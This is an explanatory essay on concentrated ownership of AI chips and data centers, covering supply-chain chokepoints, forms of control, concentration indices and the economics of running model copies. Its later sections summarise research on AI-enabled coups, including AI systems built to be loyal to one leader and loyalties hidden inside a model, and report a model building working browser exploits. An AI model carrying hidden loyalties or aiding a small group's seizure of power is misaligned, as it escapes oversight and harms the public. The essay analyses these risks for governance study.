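# Concentrated Ownership of AI Compute and Data Centers as a Cause of Power Concentration

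## What is AI compute, and what does it mean to control it?

AI compute, or simply compute, is the computing capacity available to train and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the large amount of parallel arithmetic these models need. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Companies install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centers, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. A few firms own most of the chips, and even fewer can make them. AI governance researchers therefore ask whether the owners of compute, or the governments that can give those owners orders, could gain power over everyone who depends on AI. They fear power concentration, in which a very small group can impose its decisions on everyone else without effective checks.

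### Training, inference and weights

A company trains the model behind a chatbot by running a vast body of text through many thousands of chips. After each batch, software slightly adjusts billions of numbers so that the model predicts the text a little better. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and they fit in a file. When a tenant asks the chatbot months later to write to the landlord about a broken boiler, chips in a data center read the weights and compute the letter a word or so at a time, which is called inference. The letter takes seconds, and then the same chips can handle someone else's request.

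An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. Downloading the weights avoids the cost of training, but running the model, known as inference, still requires chips for every answer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one running copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and that a model in heavy demand needs thousands. One training run uses far more compute than one answer, but there are so many answers that inference uses more compute overall. The paper cites estimates that inference's share is 80 to 90% (Nvidia) and 90% (Amazon's cloud division), as well as Google's report that inference used 60% of its machine learning energy. These figures all predate ChatGPT, so the finding that inference takes the larger share is more reliable than the exact percentages.

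Frontier developers (the companies that train models at or near the leading level of capability) keep buying compute because more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls roughly as C^(−a), where C is the training compute and a is a small positive number. Each further cut of the same percentage in error therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If a were 0.05, cutting the error by a tenth would take about eight times the compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 on. Better algorithms improve algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of capability.

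Chips differ in speed, so analysts need a common unit. The research organization Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each rated at about 2.3, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on theoretical peak speed, so two clusters with the same rating can do different amounts of useful work.

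### From the lithography machine to the user

The supply chain for AI chips starts in the Netherlands, where ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. No other company makes them. Chip factories then use these machines to make the processors. Nearly the whole world supply of AI chips passes through one firm, TSMC, most of whose plants are in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, their most expensive component, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a single package. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning that very few suppliers can perform it and others cannot quickly replace them.

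Chip designers draw up the blueprints and book the factory time. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90%, by value, of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. The Chinese designer Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

Finished chips go to data center owners. The largest are the hyperscalers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Next in size are neoclouds such as CoreWeave, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Owners also need electricity, about 1,000 watts for each chip at full load, or roughly as much as a microwave oven running nonstop. AI developers often rent their compute from these owners. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners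 Explorer* (2026). End users, like the tenant with the broken boiler, usually don't know whose chips were used to write the letter.

A firm's place in this chain affects how quickly it can harm those who depend on it. If ASML or TSMC stopped deliveries, installed chips would keep running, and customers would feel the loss over years as their machines aged. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. A data center owner can shut down a renter's service the same day by cutting off access, but it can do this only to its own renters.

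### Four kinds of control

Control of a data center can mean at least four things, and a different party can hold each one. For example, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips could be in Norway. A Canadian investment fund might have paid for the chips, a French AI developer might have rented all of them for five years, and an American company might run the building.

| Kind of control | Who holds it here | What the holder can do | Where it runs out |
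|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | The Canadian fund | Sell the chips, borrow against them, choose the next renter | The fund has promised five years of use to someone else |
| Contractual right to use | The French developer | Decide what the chips compute from day to day | If the machines stop, the developer can sue but cannot restart them |
| Physical ability to switch off | The American operator | Cut the power or the network within minutes | The operator may owe damages for breach of contract |
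| Jurisdiction | Norway | Make law for the site and order a shutdown | Somebody on the site has to obey |

Now suppose the US government wants to stop the French developer. It has no police in Norway, but the operator is American, and international law recognizes two grounds that could give both countries a claim to authority. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil, which supports Norway's claim. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, which gives the United States a claim over the operator. If the operator obeys the US government, it shuts off the chips, even though the fund still owns them and the developer still has a valid contract. Norway may order the operator to turn them back on. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) stresses that such a legal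 claim becomes actual control only through enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

Richardson and colleagues gathered 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that 18% had American operators, or 48% when weighted by investment. The second figure is rough. It uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and includes projects that were only planned, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Still, it should worry a government that expects to control a data center merely because the building is on its land. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical capacity to keep a data center running.

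Real sites split control in much the same way. OpenAI uses a data center in Abilene, Texas, that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts at about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle owns the chips. According to press reports quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site, which Oracle leases for 15 years. The Decoder names Crusoe as the operator. Jurisdiction is simple here because the companies and the land are all American.

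### Why compute is easier to govern than data or ideas

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on four properties, the first being that compute is detectable. By their figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Sites have since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares the electricity needs of the Abilene data center to those of Seattle's population and describes its site as larger than 450 soccer fields. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant. Satellite images also don't show what the machines in a data center are doing, which outsiders can learn only if the owner monitors and reports it. Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run over machines in separate places, would make detection even harder.

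Compute is also excludable. A chip that is busy with one user's work cannot do another's at the same time, and whoever physically holds the machine can deny everyone else access by unplugging it. Algorithms are harder to restrict once they are public, because they can be copied at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Published data is hard to restrict for the same reason.

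An inspector can measure compute by counting chips and multiplying by their rated speed, but nobody can measure a research team's talent in a comparable way. The supply chain is also concentrated, so a rule binding on ASML or TSMC affects nearly every advanced AI chip in the world.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and rate data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. They give trained models one "high", because few organizations can produce them. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but it is hard to dispute that a warehouse full of machines differs from a file on these properties.

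Sastry and colleagues wrote mainly for policymakers, but the four properties don't depend on who controls the compute. A data center owner can use excludability to deny access just as a regulator can. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of their own proposals. They also concede that controlling compute does little about small deployments, especially once a model's weights are public. A few dozen chips are easy to overlook, so any leverage that compute gives is over AI at scale.

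### Market share and political power

A firm's market share is its fraction of the sales, or here the capacity, in a market. This differs from political power, which *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs), adapting the sociologist Max Weber, defines as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors even when others resist. The paper calls power concentration extreme when three conditions hold: AI lets a small group acquire such power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. It lists uneven access to hardware as one way a small group could acquire this power. But a company could own 90% of the world's AI chips without disempowering most people if courts, customers and legislators could still make it act against its wishes.

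No company today has revenue equal to even 1% of world GDP, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Walmart has the largest revenue, at about 0.6% of world GDP, but this overstates its share of the world economy because revenue includes the cost of goods it buys from other firms.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, offers a test for when a company's private decisions come closest to acting as public rules. This happens when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, when they cannot easily replace the provider, when the provider makes its decisions in secret, and when no one can effectively review them. The test does not treat size as wrong in itself. A large cloud company might meet the first two conditions for an AI developer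 that rents from it. The last two depend on contracts and courts, and they can change even if the ownership of the chips does not.

Companies can also seek power in an older way, by paying for political influence. Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, asked in 1914 whether market power leads to political power. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2025) studied this question in *Political Power and Market Power*, using two decades of data on American mergers, lobbying spending and campaign contributions. They found that lobbying by the firms and their trade associations rose substantially after mergers and stayed higher. The link to campaign contributions was weaker. This is decent evidence that bigger firms try harder to shape the law, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, and the mergers were not specifically about compute.

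### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure adds up the shares of the top few firms, often four. The other is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which Albert Hirschman and Orris Herfindahl devised independently in the 1940s and 1950s, as ProMarket (2024) recounts. It squares every firm's percentage share and adds the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with a large number of small firms scores near zero. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page classifies markets that score 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

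Squaring market shares makes large firms count for more in the HHI. For example, one market might have four firms with 20% each and twenty with 1% each, while another has one firm with 65%, three with 5% each, and twenty with 1% each. The top four firms hold 80% in both markets, but only the second has a firm that could plausibly set terms on its own. The HHI reflects this difference. It is 4 × 400 + 20 × 1 = 1,620 in the first market and 4,225 + 3 × 25 + 20 × 1 = 4,320 in the second.

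Neither measure determines which kind of control to count. Suppose two companies each own half of all AI chips and rent them all out in equal shares to ten developers. The HHI is 5,000 when counted by owner but 1,000, the bottom of the moderate range, when counted by user. If both companies have their headquarters and all their data centers in one country, a count by jurisdiction gives 10,000. Epoch AI counts by owner and credits rented compute to the cloud company, so it includes Abilene in Oracle's total, not OpenAI's.

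## Who owns the world's AI compute, and who uses it?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, including almost 4 million from its own TPUs. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The neocloud CoreWeave was probably sixth with about 850,000. xAI, an AI developer that SpaceX has since bought and renamed SpaceXAI, had about 550,000.

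The 71% figure excludes early 2026 because Epoch AI's data for that quarter was not yet final. Shares can go out of date quickly, since the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal to two-fifths of all the AI compute Google owned at the end of 2025. But some TPUs now go to Anthropic, which has ordered $21 billion worth to own itself. Nvidia also told investors that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. The five companies' share could therefore have risen or fallen since.

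### Counting chips from the sellers' side

The big owners don't publish full counts of their chips, so Epoch AI works mainly from what the sellers report. It uses Nvidia's revenue and estimated chip prices to work out how many chips Nvidia sold. Nvidia discloses that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but it doesn't give each customer's share, so Epoch AI relies on financial analysts for that. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google.

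Epoch AI then checks these shares against the buyers' reported investment spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data center sales in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment spending, even though Meta was building AI data centers as fast as it could. That seemed implausible, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

It also corrects for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as it would at the average price. If h is one half and d is between 5 and 10%, that is 3 to 6% more chips.

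Other chips are simpler to assign. Epoch AI credits every TPU through 2025 to Google, every Trainium to Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese companies as a group. It estimates CoreWeave's holdings from the company's filings and xAI's from the capacity of its data centers. It then runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges and reports the median result.

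The count is least reliable outside the largest owners. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to companies that Epoch AI can't list, perhaps mostly neoclouds. The count also omits Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, though Epoch AI notes that these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. Some chips have several owners. For example, outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center, but Epoch AI credits all of it to xAI. These gaps could shift the 71% by several points but are unlikely to take it below half, because Nvidia reports that its largest customers account for about half of its data center sales, and Google and Amazon owned their custom chips outright.

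### The users are a different list

OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it runs on, so it is missing from the list of large owners. It was still probably the largest user among the frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them had for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
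|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter, which leaves about 16 million in operation. Under that assumption, the five developers used 38% of the world's working compute. With a delay of two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running, and the same 6.1 million would be half. But Google and Meta would also have had fewer working chips, so the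 true share would still be below half.

The evidence is better for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into the table's figure of 1.74 million chips. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference.

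Cost largely explains why OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute. Nvidia's GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and costs a little under $50,000 installed in a rack. At that price, Anthropic would have needed roughly $23 billion to buy the compute it was using in December 2025, before paying for buildings or power. Its revenue that year was $4.5 billion. Google spent about $90 billion on capital investment in 2025 and Microsoft about $110 billion, and both could fund that spending largely from the profits of older businesses.

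This is starting to change. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) argues that AI developers are becoming hyperscalers themselves.

Users can also change much faster than owners. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 had been running SpaceXAI's models, and its use passed to a competitor without any chips being sold. Even Google, the largest owner, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

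### Where the rest of Google's and Meta's compute goes

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives the second number from the first. About 69% of the 5 million, or 3.4 million, were running. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute serves Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers (including Anthropic) and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half, which together make up 46% of the running chips. Both guesses are uncertain, and DeepMind's real share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

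Meta had no cloud business in 2025. The software that chooses posts and advertisements for each user on Instagram and Facebook now runs on large AI models, and it supports an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that this software and the rest of Meta's core business used about half of the company's working chips, leaving the rest for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Either company could move chips from advertising or cloud rental to frontier AI if it decided the sacrifice was worth it, while OpenAI would have to find a company willing to rent it more.

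Nobody has a full breakdown of the compute that the five developers don't use. Epoch AI suggests that much of it goes to smaller developers of language models, to companies running open-weight models, and to AI for images, video and biology.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, the five largest owners have shares of about 25%, 17%, 12.5%, 11.5% and 5%. Squaring and adding them gives:

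25² + 17² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5² ≈ 1,230

The other 29% belongs to owners whose shares are mostly unknown. They add almost nothing to the index if they are all tiny, and at most 29 × 4.3, or about 125, if none is larger than CoreWeave, at 4.3%. The index for owners therefore lies between about 1,230 and 1,350, which the U.S. Department of Justice would call moderately concentrated. It would still be moderately concentrated if Google owned 5.85 million H100-equivalents, the top of its 90% range.

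The index is lower when calculated for users. The five developers' shares of the 16 million working H100-equivalents contribute about 330 points, and the total for all users can't exceed about 1,000 unless some other user is larger than OpenAI. Treating the five developers as the whole market raises the index to about 2,220, but that figure isn't very informative, because any market of five equal firms scores 2,000.

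The largest owner has a quarter of the world's AI compute, so several companies would have to act together to withhold most of it. The ownership shares don't show whether they would do that, what their contracts allow, or whether a court would stop them.

I expect the index understates how few choices the biggest renters have. OpenAI used more compute at the end of 2025 than Oracle or CoreWeave owned. Among cloud companies, only Google, Microsoft and Amazon owned enough chips to run all of OpenAI's work, and they had other customers to serve. OpenAI spreads its work over several owners, but a renter that loses one supplier needs idle chips somewhere else. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that few were idle.

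### Countries and governments

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies, rather than governments or universities, had come to own most large AI clusters. Epoch AI put the American share of cluster performance at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15% as of May 2025. Germany, Japan and France, long leaders in scientific supercomputing, had very small shares. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

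A newer method uses customs records instead of announcements. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so the records show where many of them go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何's (2026) Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Compute is far more concentrated by country than by owner. The two countries' shares since 2022 alone give an index of 72² + 10², or about 5,300, roughly four times the figure for companies.

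China's share depends heavily on whether smuggled chips are counted. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies officially own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips. Its middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle figure raises China's share to between 8 and 9%, close to the 10% from customs records. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, about four-fifths of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

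China's share also rises to about 18% in a simple count of chips, because many of its chips are slow. But measuring by peak speed can understate China's compute. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China with little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data such as model weights. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s. By peak speed, they count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference.

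None of these figures count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad toward China's share, by location or by ownership, even though those companies decide what to run on them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese AI firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, and that a US agency has begun mapping how they do it.

Governments own little AI compute directly. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together hold about 78% of the world total. Adding the Chinese buyers, which Epoch AI counts as companies, brings the figure to about 83%. Government agencies and universities share the remaining 17% with dozens of neoclouds. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects meant to strengthen a country's own AI capacity. Epoch AI notes that governments generally promote these projects, while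 corporations own them.

Governments can also have authority over chips they don't own, but a firm may be based in one country and operate mostly in others. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, only one of which involves work on Swiss soil. Vietnam shows the opposite pattern, with four positions on its territory and only one linked to a Vietnamese firm. The Swiss government would therefore have to act through companies whose plants are mostly abroad, while the Vietnamese government would have to act through local plants that are mostly foreign-owned.

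## If anyone can copy a model, why would compute still decide who can use it at scale?

Concentrated ownership of chips still matters when anyone can copy a model, because running the model takes chips. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights that fit in about 500 gigabytes, and someone with a fast connection can download them in an afternoon. But an organization with a thousand times as many chips as another can get far more work out of the same file.

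The argument that compute is a source of power therefore has three steps: chips let their owner run copies of a model, the copies do useful work, and that work brings influence over other people. The first step is mostly arithmetic, but the other two are less certain.

### How many copies can a chip run?

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the chips perform one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. A parameter is the same thing as a weight, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token (many large models leave most of theirs idle at any moment). To count copies, divide the operations the chips carry out each second by the operations one copy needs:

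copies = (chips × peak operations per second × utilization) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 10% utilization, meaning it reaches 10% of that peak in practice, it performs 2 × 10¹⁴. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a copy writing 50 tokens per second needs 10¹³ operations per second. Each chip can therefore run about 20 copies. A holder of 1,000 chips could run 20,000 copies, and a holder of 1.7 million, about what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, could run 34 million.

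Outsiders can only guess at the right inputs for a closed model. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 50 to 300 billion active parameters and utilization at 5 to 30%. Those ranges move the result a lot:

| Active parameters | Utilization | Copies per chip | Copies on 1,000 chips | Copies on 1.7 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 5% | 3.3 | 3,300 | 5.7 million |
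| 100 billion | 10% | 20 | 20,000 | 34 million |
| 50 billion | 30% | 120 | 120,000 | 204 million |

Across the rows, the number of copies per chip varies by a factor of 36, but the larger holder always has 1,700 times as many copies as the smaller one. The ratio is therefore much more reliable than the counts, provided both holders run the same model equally well.

The number of workers a copy can replace depends on how many tokens their work takes. On programming tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, so a person's eight-hour day corresponds to between 800,000 and 8 million. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million a day, enough to replace anywhere from half a worker to five, on tasks the model can do at all. Epoch AI used a different method, comparing the tokens OpenAI generated each day with the number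 equivalent to a person's work. In October 2025, it estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the 480,000 H100-equivalents it then used for inference, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. The formula gives 9.6 million copies for the same chips, which is close to Epoch's estimate, although with ranges this wide the agreement is partly luck.

No developer would give all its chips to inference. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and R&D. The same split would cut the 34 million copies to 17 million.

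### Where memory changes the count

The formula treats arithmetic as the bottleneck, but a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzed Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read all the weights from memory once, whether it is serving one user or hundreds. In a simplified version of the calculation, the rack generates about 1,150 tokens a second for a single user and about 670,000 in total for 870 users. Beyond that point, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding users does not increase total output.

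An organization that runs a model for only a few tasks wastes most of its hardware's capacity, but this disadvantage mostly disappears at a fairly small scale. An organization that can keep one GB200 rack busy should get nearly as much output per chip as a company with thousands of racks. One rack costs about $3.5 million, at just under $50,000 per chip.

Long tasks reduce the count much more. The chips have to store intermediate results, called the KV cache, for every token a copy has read. For Kimi K2.6, 8,000 tokens of input take up about 280 megabytes per user. At the same rate, 128,000 tokens would take about 4.5 gigabytes. Inputs that long are common when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with software tools, because the record of earlier steps keeps growing. Epoch AI estimated that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate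 20 billion tokens a second with the shorter input but only 500 million with the longer one. At 50 tokens a second per copy, each chip could run about 118 copies with the shorter input and about 3 with the longer one. Some of that drop comes from the computation needed to read the input, which the formula also leaves out.

A chip can also run out of memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes chips that use little of their arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth because they have no room for more users' data. Peak operations per second is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents, measured this way, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while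 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents probably understates the lead of whoever has the newest chips.

### Longer reasoning makes copies scarcer

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it spends more compute reasoning before it replies. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens if much of AI's further progress comes from this kind of spending. Earlier studies suggested that using ten times as much inference on a task often helped as much as using three to ten times as much compute in pre-training, the main stage of training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

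effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a thousand times as much inference is worth 2.1 orders of magnitude of pre-training, or about 125 times as much compute.

Suppose a valuable capability appears only when the model spends 100 times as much inference on each task. The same chips then complete 1% as many tasks. The holder of 1,000 chips, who could run 20,000 copies, can now run the equivalent of 200, and the holder of 1.7 million drops from 34 million to 340,000. The ratio between them hasn't changed, but 200 may be too few to run a business on, while 340,000 is still a very large workforce. Ord concludes that both open weights and stolen weights would then be less valuable. A thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost at the scale of today's leading services.

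Inference scaling also lets money buy better answers, not just more of them. With an older model, someone with little compute could answer any single question as well as someone with a lot. Now a large holder of compute can put thousands of times more of it into one hard problem. When Ord wrote, OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version of its model that reasoned longest. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that AI could compound incumbents' advantages if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents.

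A shortage of compute would further limit who can use models at scale. Epoch AI found that several rough indicators of demand for tokens were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, while supply was growing about 3.4-fold. If that continues, it expects the price of the most capable models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. It stresses that demand is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

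Extra reasoning helps most with tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and with many methods, adding more compute eventually stops helping. Ord also points out that inference scaling could leave more room for small firms, because a newcomer needs less money up front if most of the cost comes with each use instead of with one huge training run.

A bigger complication is that developers can train the benefits of long reasoning into the weights. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Without search, its final network reached a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Anyone who stole that network could have run a strong player at almost no cost. With search, the same network reached 5,185, far above any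 human. If language models behave similarly, copied weights could be very valuable, but whoever could afford to run them longer would still have a large advantage.

### Labor that replaces political cooperation

Rulers need soldiers to follow orders, officials to process permits and arrests, and workers to produce what the state taxes. When enough of them refuse, a ruler can lose power. The leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow gave up within days, after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

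*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, argues that if advanced AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize or keep power without winning over many people. It warns about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, loyalties that developers hide inside a model, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Compute matters most for the third, because even if everyone has the weights, only someone with a great many chips can run an AI workforce the size of a government's.

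If each copy of a model replaces between half a worker and five workers, 1,000 chips could do the work of 10,000 to 100,000 people, about as many as a large ministry employs. The US federal government employs roughly 2 million civilians. If the copies were good enough, the holder of 1.7 million chips could replace that whole workforce many times over.

AI models aren't good enough yet to replace human staff. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's overall capability index. A research organization's tasks are harder than much routine office work, so models could still replace many officials before they meet that standard.

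Physical force is harder to connect to data centers. A drone can carry its own small chip, so owning a large cluster gives no obvious control over it. A ruler who depends on data centers also depends on the technicians and power plant crews who keep them running. These workers are far fewer than the soldiers in an army, which makes them easier to watch or pay off, but a small group of them could shut down the whole system.

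### Some dangerous uses need few copies

The number of copies someone can run matters little when one success is enough. Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An individual attacker could afford that. More than 200 million people use the browser, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*.

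Surveillance may also need less compute than the talk of millions of copies suggests. Under the example's assumptions, 1,000 chips can process a million tokens a second, or 86 billion a day. If the average person writes 2,000 tokens of messages a day, that is enough to read all the messages of 43 million people, more than the population of Poland. Analyzing suspicious messages more deeply would take extra compute, but only a small fraction of messages would need it. A government that can already intercept the messages doesn't need to be among the world's largest owners of compute to have a model read them all.

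This objection is right about individual attacks and some tools of repression. Dispersing compute would therefore not make AI safe, and counting the largest owners will miss some dangerous actors. The objection weakens the argument about power concentration less, because a group that wants to impose its decisions on everyone has to keep doing so. A few copies of a model might be enough to break into a ministry's computers, but doing the ministry's work every day after its staff have walked out would take many thousands.

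### Does a thousand times the labor give a thousand times the result?

In research, compute probably doesn't decide who can use a model at scale. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) distinguishes making goods from making discoveries. Twice the workers and machines can make twice as many chairs, but two teams that discover the same thing have produced little more than one team would. Some steps also have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would still have to find improvements, install them and test them. When AIs do the research, copies of one model also share its biases and tend to miss the same things. Trammell expects better tools for dividing and combining work to let more researchers work usefully in parallel over time, but nobody has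 measured how fast.

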